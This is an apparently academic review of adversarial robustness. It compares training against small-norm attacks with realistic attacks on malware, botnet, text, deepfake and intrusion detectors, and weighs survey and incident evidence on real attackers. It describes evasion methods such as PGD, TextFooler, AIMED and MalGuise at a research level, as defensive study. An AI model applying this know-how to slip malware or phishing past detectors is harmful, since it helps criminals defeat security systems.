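The guarantee also weakens when the attacker uses a different norm. An l2 certificate covers l-infinity changes up to its radius divided by the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image with a radius of 0.64, that is 0.64/55.4, or about 3/255, less than half the usual limit of 8/255. Most rotations and shifts fall outside such certificates.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They infer this from how researchers present certificates, not from cases of misplaced trust, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. Even if users aren't misled, a stable answer can still be incorrect.

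### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Researchers who use small-norm tests can reply that a model should at least resist changes too small to matter to a person. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too.

The reply is sound for an attacker who uploads image files and controls every pixel. It is weaker for an attacker with a printed sign or a working program, who cannot make most of the changes in the perturbation set. Defending against changes this attacker cannot make lowers accuracy without hindering the attack. Meeting a minimum requirement should also leave a model no worse in other ways. The runs with the smallest limits by Kang and colleagues come close to that, improving the l-infinity score, the l2 score and the average over the six other attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Raising the l-infinity limit from 4 to 16 or 32 lowered both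 clean accuracy and the average over the other attacks, although that average stayed well above the one for ordinary training. The MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that some harm can begin at small limits.

Small changes are also easy to study, because an experimenter can generate as many test inputs as needed and copy each label from the original without asking anyone whether the content has survived. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the test as a toy problem for that reason and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues accept the test as basic research but object to papers that present the results as improvements in security, and the test's ease of measurement does not answer that objection.

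Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that the solutions had not carried over. The scores Kang and colleagues reported a year later show that they partly do, and that a program can automatically test changes other than those with small norms. The fog, snow and warping attacks follow Gilmer and colleagues' proposal to keep some kinds of change out of training and use them only for testing. People must still choose strengths at which the picture keeps its content, and such a test covers only the changes its designers thought of. A defender who has a particular attacker in mind can learn more by testing the changes that attacker can make.

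## Experiments with realistic attacks and limited attacker knowledge

Many malware detectors classify a program using only a list of numbers, called features, that separate software extracts from it. Features include the size of the file, the number of functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. A *feature-level attack* changes these numbers directly, while an *object-level attack* (which researchers often call a "problem-space attack") changes the object the numbers describe, such as a program, a message or network traffic.

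PGD is a feature-level attack, so it changes the features a model receives, not the file they came from. This hardly matters for an attacker who uploads images, because the features are the pixel values and almost any set of pixel values makes a valid picture. It matters a great deal for programs, because altered features are hard to turn back into a program. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives three reasons. The conversion from program to features can't be reversed, so the altered features don't determine what file to write. The new program must still do its malicious work. Changes to a program also have side effects on other features. For instance, adding an imported function may also change the file's size and byte counts.

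### How a standard attack produces impossible inputs

A *domain constraint* is a rule that every real object of a certain kind obeys. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from the detection of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Three of the features that describe network traffic must satisfy

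$$\text{total bytes} = \text{connections} \times \text{bytes per connection}$$

Suppose a hijacked computer makes 10 connections of 500 bytes each, or 5,000 bytes in total. PGD changes each feature separately, in whichever direction raises the loss. It might lower the number of connections to 9 and raise the bytes per connection to 520 and the total to 5,100. But 9 connections of 520 bytes make 4,680 bytes, so no traffic can have all three values. An attack that satisfies the constraint would change the number of connections and the bytes per connection, then calculate the total from them.

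Training against inputs that real attackers would not send may lower accuracy without stopping any real attacks. But a real attacker might send ten times as many bytes as before, a change far larger than any epsilon used in training. The standard perturbation set can therefore be too large in some directions and too small in others.

### Training on cheap attacks and testing with realistic ones

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether a defender can train a model on unrealistic examples and still protect it against realistic attacks. The main advantage of unrealistic examples is that they are faster to generate.

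| Task | Unrealistic attack | Seconds per example | Realistic attack | Seconds per example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | PWWS | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text classification | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | TextFooler | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet detection | PGD | 0.12 | FENCE | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware detection | PGD | 0.002 | AIMED | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. The defender spends most of this time, because training needs thousands of examples and an attacker needs only one that works. In these experiments, the attacker found one within about four tries on average.

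The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The models trained for one pass on unaltered text and four passes on attacked text. The attacks TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, while DeepWordBug replaces letters. From "poorly executed comedy", TextFooler might make "faintly executed comedy" and DeepWordBug "pKorly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Still, TextFooler is only roughly realistic, since "faintly" hardly means "poorly".

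For botnet detection, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks on traffic from three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. The FENCE attack uses the gradient, as PGD does. It picks the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, then adjusts every feature linked to it by a constraint. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the constraints they checked, and none of PGD's did.

The malware experiment used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on 24,222 features of Windows programs. The AIMED attack makes ten changes to a program file, runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works, and produces new variants from the most promising ones. PGD needs a gradient, which a random forest lacks, so the PGD examples were computed on a neural network trained for the same task. The forest was then retrained once with the altered examples added.

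The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack after each kind of training.

| Data | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News stories (AG News) | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
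| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For botnet detection, training on unrealistic attacks protected as well as training on realistic ones. For text it gave part of the benefit, and for malware almost none. Adding more unrealistic examples didn't help. Four times as much DeepWordBug training never matched TextFooler training, and raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 left robust accuracy flat. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples do not help on a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase can't establish that, but the results are a sensible reason to try a small batch first.

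The loss of clean accuracy on text was small but not always negligible. Training with TextFooler lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points on film reviews and 2.6 on tweets, and training with DeepWordBug lowered it by 3.9 on tweets. For malware, retraining with AIMED raised clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%.

For botnets, they measured clean performance with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random botnet example a higher score than a random normal one (guessing gives 50%). On Virut, AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after PGD training and to 71.9% after FENCE training. PGD takes less compute than FENCE, the realistic attack, and training on it lowered AUC less, possibly because they stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the model.

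The perfect botnet scores warrant some caution. The paper's table shows 100%, but parts of its text give slightly lower figures, including a robust accuracy of 99.7%. AUC also doesn't depend on the detector's threshold for classifying traffic as botnet, so it would not show whether the trained detectors had begun to flag much more normal traffic. On Rbot, the ordinary detector's AUC was only 63.5%, so robust accuracy there describes a detector that was already poor.

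### Direction and size of the changes

To explain the differences between tasks, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that each attack made. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move an input the same way and 0 when they move it at right angles. They measured size with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the original to the altered example}}{\text{distance from the original to the nearest real example of the target class}}$$

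A value of 1 means that the attack moved the example as far as the nearest real example of the class it was imitating.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware (PGD and AIMED) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

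On botnets, PGD and FENCE changed examples in nearly the same direction, 14 to 28 degrees apart. On Neris, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. A model trained with PGD to rely less on that feature would also resist FENCE. On malware, the angle between PGD's and AIMED's changes was about 67 degrees, and AIMED's were vastly larger. Raising epsilon, the limit on the size of PGD's changes, would not have made them as large as AIMED's, because they stopped growing once epsilon reached 0.1.

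AIMED's average size of 42.26 may depend on a few extreme programs, so the difference in direction is the more reliable finding. The paper's table lists a standard deviation of 629 beside another attack whose mean is 0.02. That figure is impossible for that attack and almost certainly belongs to AIMED.

Direction and size cannot fully explain when training on unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones. The two text attacks, DeepWordBug and TextFooler, are about as similar in direction as PGD and FENCE are on Neris and Virut, and much closer in size. Yet training on DeepWordBug gave only partial protection against TextFooler, while training on PGD gave full protection against FENCE, whose changes were about four times as large. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so training on DeepWordBug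 left much of the relevant region uncovered.

The malware test also included MoEvA2, a feature-level attack that obeyed every constraint the researchers had written down. Retraining on its examples gave 75.75% robust accuracy, slightly below ordinary training, so obeying the known constraints was not enough to improve robustness. MoEvA2 changed mainly features that count byte values, where the constraints were easy to satisfy, while AIMED also changed many features that describe imported functions. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, only a fifth less than AIMED.

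The three tasks differed in training procedure as well as in the realism of the attacks. The botnet models faced new attacks throughout training, as in the standard method, while the malware detector received one fixed batch of examples, and its PGD examples came from a different model. This procedure could explain some of PGD's failure on malware. But it can improve robustness, since the same retraining with AIMED's examples raised robust accuracy by 19 points.

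### Later tests on malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) removed that difference by testing PGD training on a neural network that PGD can attack directly. The detector converts each Windows program into a picture and classifies the picture. Every month it retrains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 recent ones. PGD alters the picture, whether or not a working program could produce the altered version. MalGuise, the realistic attack, reroutes function calls inside the program through added instructions that have no effect. It checks the detector's score after each trial change and lets the file grow by at most 5%.

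The detection rates without an attack cover all the test malware and are averaged over three settings at which the detector wrongly flags 0.5% to 2% of harmless programs. The rates under attack cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack.

| Adversarial training | Detected without attack | Detected under PGD (8/255) | Detected under MalGuise | Hours of computation |
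|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0% | 87.1% | 0.24 |
| PGD, all programs | 57.5% | 87.9% | 89.8% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent programs only | 70.0% | 0% | 94.9% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, all programs | 31.3% | 0% | 96.8% | 18.40 |

PGD training lowered ordinary detection by nearly 13 points and did not reliably improve detection of the realistic attack, MalGuise. The 2.7-point improvement was smaller than the variation between months, and four of the six PGD-trained versions did worse against MalGuise than the detector without adversarial training. Training with MalGuise on recent programs lowered ordinary detection by only 0.3 points but gave no protection against PGD. A defender who expects altered programs can accept this weakness, because an attacker who can submit only working programs cannot use the pictures PGD produces.

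The realistic training also took slightly less time than PGD training. Li and colleagues ran MalGuise once, before training, on a small number of recent programs, with 30 copies running in parallel. Extending it to the older programs took over 17 more hours and ruined ordinary detection. The enormous time ratio for malware in the 2022 study therefore applies to each example, and a defender who needs few examples may spend much less time overall.

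Adversarial training could add little protection against MalGuise, because the detector already caught 87% of the altered programs without it. Li and colleagues reproduced a success rate above 90% for MalGuise against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes, so the attack is not weak in general. The malware that all nine versions detect also skews towards easy cases, because one version detects less than a third of all malware.

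Older experiments gave similar results, with an important exception. On Android malware, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that retraining on feature-level attacks did not give high robustness against object-level ones. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found the same for detectors that examine the structure of PDF files. But feature-level training worked for these detectors with one added constraint, that the training attack leave unchanged the conserved features, which a malicious file needs in order to function. MoEvA2's longer list of constraints did not achieve this for Windows programs.

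In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) found that training on examples corresponding to real Android apps helped preserve clean accuracy. How much these examples improved robustness depended on the data, the features and the type of classifier.

Standard training is thus an unreliable substitute for realistic training. It worked on botnets but failed on two kinds of Windows malware detector. A defender can't tell from robust accuracy under PGD whether it will work, because Li and colleagues' PGD-trained detector did very well on that measure but still failed. The defender therefore needs some realistic examples for testing, even if they hope to train on ones that are easier to generate, though testing requires far fewer realistic examples than training.

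### Attackers who lack the model

Realistic attackers may also know less than the standard attacker and have to rely on transfer attacks. A defender might hope that adversarial training would stop these attacks with less loss of accuracy.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested adversarial training against an attacker with limited knowledge, using Magika, a public model that identifies file types. The defender trained a private model of the same design on adversarial examples, and the attacker computed attacks on the public one. This helped when the attacker could change about five bytes of a file, but attacks still transferred when the limit was higher. The training still lowered clean accuracy, from 99% to 97% with a training limit of ten bytes and to below 90% with fifteen. An attacker could also train a similar private model and use it to compute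 attacks.

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) varied the attacker's position more systematically. Deepfake detectors classify a picture of a face as genuine or as altered or generated by AI. The benchmark covers five detector designs, each trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and manipulated videos. The attacks are FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), PGD and FPBA, which was designed to fool deepfake detectors and alters both pixels and frequency patterns. Each attack may change a colour value by up to 9/255.

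The attacker uses an ordinary detector to compute altered pictures, then submits them to the target, which has either the same design or a different one. The pictures come from either FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF-V2, a second collection made with a different face-swapping method. Serrano and colleagues trained the defended detectors from scratch on 80% unaltered and 20% attacked pictures. They tried attacks made on the detector's own design and on several designs.

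The table shows robust accuracy averaged over the five detectors and three attacks. "Same" and "other" refer to the design the attacker used to compute the altered pictures.

| Attacks in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 31.3% | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| FGSM, own design | 68.5% | 62.9% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| PGD, own design | 79.8% | 65.8% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
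| PGD, several designs | 83.9% | 85.6% | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| FPBA, own design | 71.4% | 55.7% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| FPBA, several designs | 67.8% | 74.1% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| All three, own design | 98.9% | 79.9% | 40.9% | 39.2% |
| All three, several designs | 94.8% | 93.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% |

On FaceForensics++, every kind of adversarial training helped a great deal. Training on attacks from several designs helped most when the attacker used a different design from the target's. On Celeb-DF, most kinds made the detectors less robust than ordinary training did. Only the two FPBA versions in the table improved both Celeb-DF figures, and by no more than seven points.

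Performance on clean images barely changed. AUC on FaceForensics++ was 95.4% with ordinary training and between 94.3% and 95.5% with adversarial training. On Celeb-DF it rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. Image classifiers usually lose much more accuracy from adversarial training, but this training was also less demanding, because four-fifths of the images were clean and the attacks were generated with ordinary models instead of the detector being trained.

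The test was also less demanding, because the attacker used an undefended copy of the detector, not the defended one. Serrano and colleagues use "white-box" for the case where the copy has the same data and design as the detector. Attacks from such a copy made the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues look far more robust than it was, so the 98.9% figure doesn't show how the detector would fare against an attacker who had its parameters.

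In the Celeb-DF tests, the attacker's and defender's models were all trained on FaceForensics++, so only the test pictures differ. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution, but they never tested an attacker who had trained on other data. The detectors also struggled with Celeb-DF before any attack. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on the benchmark's balanced classes, and nearly all the Celeb-DF figures are at or below that level. Serrano and colleagues don't report the error rate on unaltered pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the attack.

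Another comparison gives clearer evidence of harm. Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. These detectors had higher robust accuracy than ordinary detectors facing the same attack in all six combinations on FaceForensics++, but lower robust accuracy in all six on Celeb-DF. For FPBA computed on the target's own design, robust accuracy rose from 14.2% to 64.3% on FaceForensics++ and fell from 54.5% to 35.9% on Celeb-DF. The researchers suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the traces of particular attacks. If so, a defender who is unsure of both the attack and the source of the pictures might do better with ordinary training.

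Serrano and colleagues also report a mitigation rate, meant to measure the relative fall in successful attacks. For PGD training on Celeb-DF with the same design, this rate is positive (10.3%) although the attack success rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. They may have averaged the relative changes for each detector and attack, which can give the opposite sign to the change in the overall success rate, so the success rates are safer to rely on.

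### Attacks on tabular data

Realistic attacks are not always slower or weaker than standard ones. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a network intrusion detector, using 1,000 samples. The detector is a CatBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It uses four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. Its accuracy on ordinary traffic was 99.74%.

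The detector receives the protocol and the connection state as sets of columns, one for each possible value, with 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, put numbers as high as 247,739 in these columns. It changed the detector's classification of 81.8% of samples. When Silva and colleagues forced the attack's final outputs back into valid form, that fell to 42.9%, so nearly half of the apparent vulnerability came from inputs that cannot exist.

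A2PM, an attack that preserves the structure of tabular data, changed the model's prediction on 89.2% of samples. It processed the whole set in 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. The valid version of HopSkipJump was probably weak because it searched among invalid inputs and corrected them only at the end. A defender who tested only that version would have greatly underestimated the danger.

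Silva and colleagues combine such results into a score from 0 to 100 that discounts unrealistic examples. Against the strongest attacks, the detector scored 73 with the original image attacks and 13 with the realistic set. They present this gap as a warning about testing with the wrong attacks, but only the realistic set included A2PM. Without A2PM, their formula gives the realistic set a score of about 56. Most of the 60-point gap therefore comes from adding A2PM, a better attack, rather than from making the original attacks realistic.

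The study did not test adversarial training, so it can inform the choice of a training attack but does not show whether the training would work. Its realism checks are also limited. They cover each feature separately, leaving dependencies between features to future work, and do not establish that malicious traffic would still work as an attack after A2PM had changed its protocol or connection state.

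### Why a simulated attacker is still not an observed one

A realistic attack algorithm produces objects that could exist, but they may not be the ones that criminals choose. AIMED modifies files using a fixed list of changes. In the examples used for retraining, it altered 266 features every time and never added an imported library. A detector trained and tested on AIMED may have reached 95% partly by recognising traces of that tool, and an attacker with other tools would leave different traces.

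Testing on a second attack helps with this problem. Training on TextFooler also raised text classifiers' robust accuracy against PWWS, from 12.2% to 27.5% on film reviews, but the two attacks are similar because both replace words with synonyms. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that training on a varied collection of altered malware protected better against an unseen attacker than training on examples optimised one at a time. The two training methods lowered F1, a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms, by an average of 3.1 and 5.6 points in the first month of testing. In later months, the training slightly improved most classifiers' performance, perhaps because some of the altered programs resembled malware that appeared later.

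The simulated attackers may also be less capable than real ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes repeated trouble getting published malware generators to work reliably, and many of the generated samples fooled only the weaker classifiers. A criminal who spends weeks on one target could do better than a generator with default settings.

In other respects the simulations may make the attack easier than it would be in practice. MalGuise can try up to 240 changes per program and receives the detector's score each time, although a deployed system may reveal only a verdict, or nothing at all. The deepfake attacker has models trained on the defender's dataset, and his pictures reach the detector without being recompressed. Researchers chose all these conditions, and none of the main experiments above tested a model on inputs that a real attacker had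 altered to evade it.

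## Deployed systems and practitioners: what attackers do and can reach

Evidence about real attackers has to come from the owners of deployed systems, who seldom share it. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, some participants from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied two systems in commercial use and a contest in which people tried to evade a detector.

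PGD and the Square Attack are *optimised attacks*, in which a program searches for a change that fools a particular model. The paper's title refers only to attacks that use gradients, but a defender also needs to know whether criminals use optimised attacks of any kind.

### Phishing pages that a commercial detector doubted

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its commercial phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, human experts had to check about 9,000 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence.

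Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* examines a small part of the rest more closely, and its website has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. The techniques had been known for decades and still worked against a modern detector.

A phishing page that an attacker deliberately alters to evade a detector is an adversarial example, whether the attacker uses an old trick or PGD. The case study is therefore good evidence that attackers evade models and that simple methods are often enough. It also suggests that standard adversarial training would have done little for this detector, because training on small changes to known pages is unlikely to help with a page that resembles none of them. More varied training data might help.

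The study is weaker evidence that attackers never use optimised attacks, because it covers only pages that left the detector uncertain. PGD keeps raising the loss, so it could make a detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, and nobody would then send that page to an expert. The sample is also small. If 1% of the pages in the group had come from optimised attacks, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 37% of the time. A screenshot also may not show how an attacker found a change. Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their conference presentation that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

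### Spam detection in layers

Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the early layers as meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and is not immediate.

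This design makes an optimised black-box attack much harder. The Square Attack, for example, may need thousands of queries for a single picture. A spammer using it on Facebook would have to get thousands of similar messages past layers designed to stop them. He would also have to wait for each result, and might not know which layer produced it.

Robust accuracy describes only one part of such a system. Suppose an attack fools the last model 90% of the time, but only 5% of the attacker's messages get past the earlier layers. About 4.5% of the messages then get through the whole system. Adversarial training that halved the attack's success against the last model would reduce this to 2.25%, but so would a simple rule that halved the share of messages passing the earlier layers. The rule might leave the model's clean accuracy unchanged, though it could block some legitimate messages.

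### A contest won by expertise

Participants in the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing contest had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

Attacks are commonly compared by the number of queries they use, and the winning team's attack used fewer. A criminal who wants a working page quickly might still prefer the other team's approach. The contest shows that people who understand phishing can evade a detector in a few hundred tries without an optimised attack, though it leaves open how the teams would have attacked a detector whose parameters they knew.

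Researchers rarely count this kind of labour when they study attacks and defences. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of the three included people's time. Papers on attacks usually reported the number of queries, and papers on defences reported lost performance.

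The researchers conclude that a threat model should cover the whole system and the costs to both attackers and defenders. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This second conclusion depends on how much attackers can find out about deployed models, which the case studies do not measure.

### What outsiders can reach

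In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023, the respondents answered questions about one of their projects, including whether outsiders could obtain the model, submit inputs or see outputs.

In 4.1% of cases, or about 11 projects, outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack, meaning they could obtain the model and submit inputs to it. When Grosse and colleagues no longer required that the attacker have the model, the share rose to 34.6%. In the most common arrangement, at 32.8%, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but had access to neither the model nor its training data. In another 25.1%, they had no access at all.

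A further 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results. An attacker who cannot see the results cannot use a query-based attack, which depends on seeing whether each attempt worked, but can still use a transfer attack. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on attackers who know neither the model nor its data.

The survey also asked how many queries outsiders could make. The table lists the answers beside the number of queries the black-box attacks in 11 papers needed, which Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review.

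| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries, but few respondents reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker. The mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. At least 24.1% of respondents allow 1,000 queries or more, and at least 28.9% allow 100 or more, so reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would add only about five percentage points to the share of systems it can reach.

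Attacks that need only a few queries would bring the larger gain, because they could also reach the 15.5% of systems that allow fewer than 100. A strict limit would hinder human experts too. Neither of the two contest teams could have finished its work from a single account limited to 100 queries.

### How far the survey can be trusted

These percentages are shares of all 271 respondents, including those who skipped the question. Seventy people submitted incomplete questionnaires, and 68 skipped at least one of the four questions about access. If all 11 white-box cases came from the 203 people who answered all four, they would make up 5.4% of that group. The missing answers therefore barely affect the conclusion that white-box access is rare, but they add more uncertainty to the black-box figure.

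The black-box figure is also uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. According to its text, 39.5% of respondents let outsiders query their model, but the access patterns in one of its tables add up to at least 46.4%. The 34.6% is best read as roughly a third to a half.

Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about six points, but that assumes a random sample, and they recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities. The respondents all spoke English, and about three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. Only 51.7% said they had models in production, so some answers probably describe systems that no outsider could have reached yet.

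The survey's mix of industries matters more for judging adversarial training, because only 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity, where attackers have an obvious reason to evade a model. The survey gives no separate figure for malware or phishing detectors, whose owners may allow more or less access than average.

Besides access, a successful attacker needs a reason to attack, an altered input that still serves the attacker's purpose, and a way past the rest of the system. A hospital model that anyone may query could be easy to fool and still attract no attackers. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may instead be higher than reported, because respondents could describe only the routes they knew about.

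### What practitioners have seen

In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI system at work (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*).

That figure greatly overstates the number of known attacks on models. Only five of the 24 described one in their free-text answers, and two of those involved tampering with training data. The other answers described data breaches or ordinary security problems, or were too vague to classify.

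The remaining three descriptions concerned evasion. One described users who spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. The other two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Only the recruitment case is a fairly clear example of evasion, and it shows no sign of an optimised attack. In answer to a different question, a respondent described a manual black-box attack in which users posted different comments to see which ones triggered a spam filter, then shared what they had learned.

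About half of respondents (49.6%) thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. A question about the most pressing security challenges came before any mention of a particular attack. Only three answers were about evasion, while 35 were about ordinary security problems such as controlling who has access to a system.

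Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant usually gave practical reasons. Eleven said that attackers could not get at the inputs, ten that the attack did not apply to their use of AI, and seven that nobody would have a motive. These are reasonable grounds for not using adversarial training if they are true of the system in question. The 15 respondents in IT security rated evasion as more relevant than the others did, which suggests that attitudes depend partly on exposure to attackers.

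Both surveys predate today's AI products, and up to 35 respondents to the earlier one were academics without industry experience. Only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so many respondents might not have recognised an attack.

### What incident databases contain

Incident collections cover more systems than a survey can, but they include only events that somebody noticed and made public. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), journalists, users and researchers submit the entries in the AI Incident Database. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections, in a version updated with figures from July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries. Most of the nine draw on media articles rather than reports by the affected organisations, and few focus on attacks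 against AI systems.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled 32 incidents, some from published reports and others they had collected themselves. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. The published reports usually gave too little detail about the company and its system for the researchers to properly examine the attackers' motives.

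*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques and case studies. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without any malicious purpose. Such cases prove that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would profit from it, so incident counts can be too high as well as too low.

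### From few recorded attacks to low risk

Some researchers treat the lack of recorded attacks as a reason not to adopt defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems take substantial resources and bring little benefit. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds that attackers lack the model's gradients, that these systems are not built for outsiders to query, and that the constraints between traffic features make gradient-based attacks harder still.

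More recent work does not add much independent evidence. Much like earlier work, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, and have not used optimised attacks on a large scale. But it supports this with Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) and the incident study by Grosse and colleagues (2024). Its agreement with them shows that experts still find the claim credible, but does not show that anyone has checked it again.

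The absence of records is informative only if attacks would usually leave records. Suppose attackers carry out N optimised attacks in a year, and each has a probability q of being noticed, recognised for what it is and made public. If the attacks are independent and q is small, the chance of finding no record at all is about

$$P(\text{no records}) \approx e^{-Nq}$$

If each attack has probability q of becoming public, the chance that N attacks leave no public record falls to 5% when N is about 3/q. If one attack in ten became public, a year without a record would be strong evidence that there were no more than about 30 attacks. If only one in a thousand did, there would be about a 61% chance that none of 500 attacks appeared in the databases.

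Nobody knows q, but there are reasons to think it is low. When a detector passes a malicious file, the failure looks the same whether the attacker used PGD, the attacker used an older evasion technique, or the detector made an error. The two respondents had this problem when they could not tell whether vehicle errors were intentional. A company that identifies an attack also has little reason to publicise a weakness in its product.

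Low reporting alone cannot explain why so few optimised attacks are recorded, because companies also hide or overlook other attacks, yet reports of phishing and stolen passwords are plentiful. The records are therefore reasonable evidence that optimised attacks are much rarer than simple ones, unless they are also much harder to notice, but poor evidence that they never happen.

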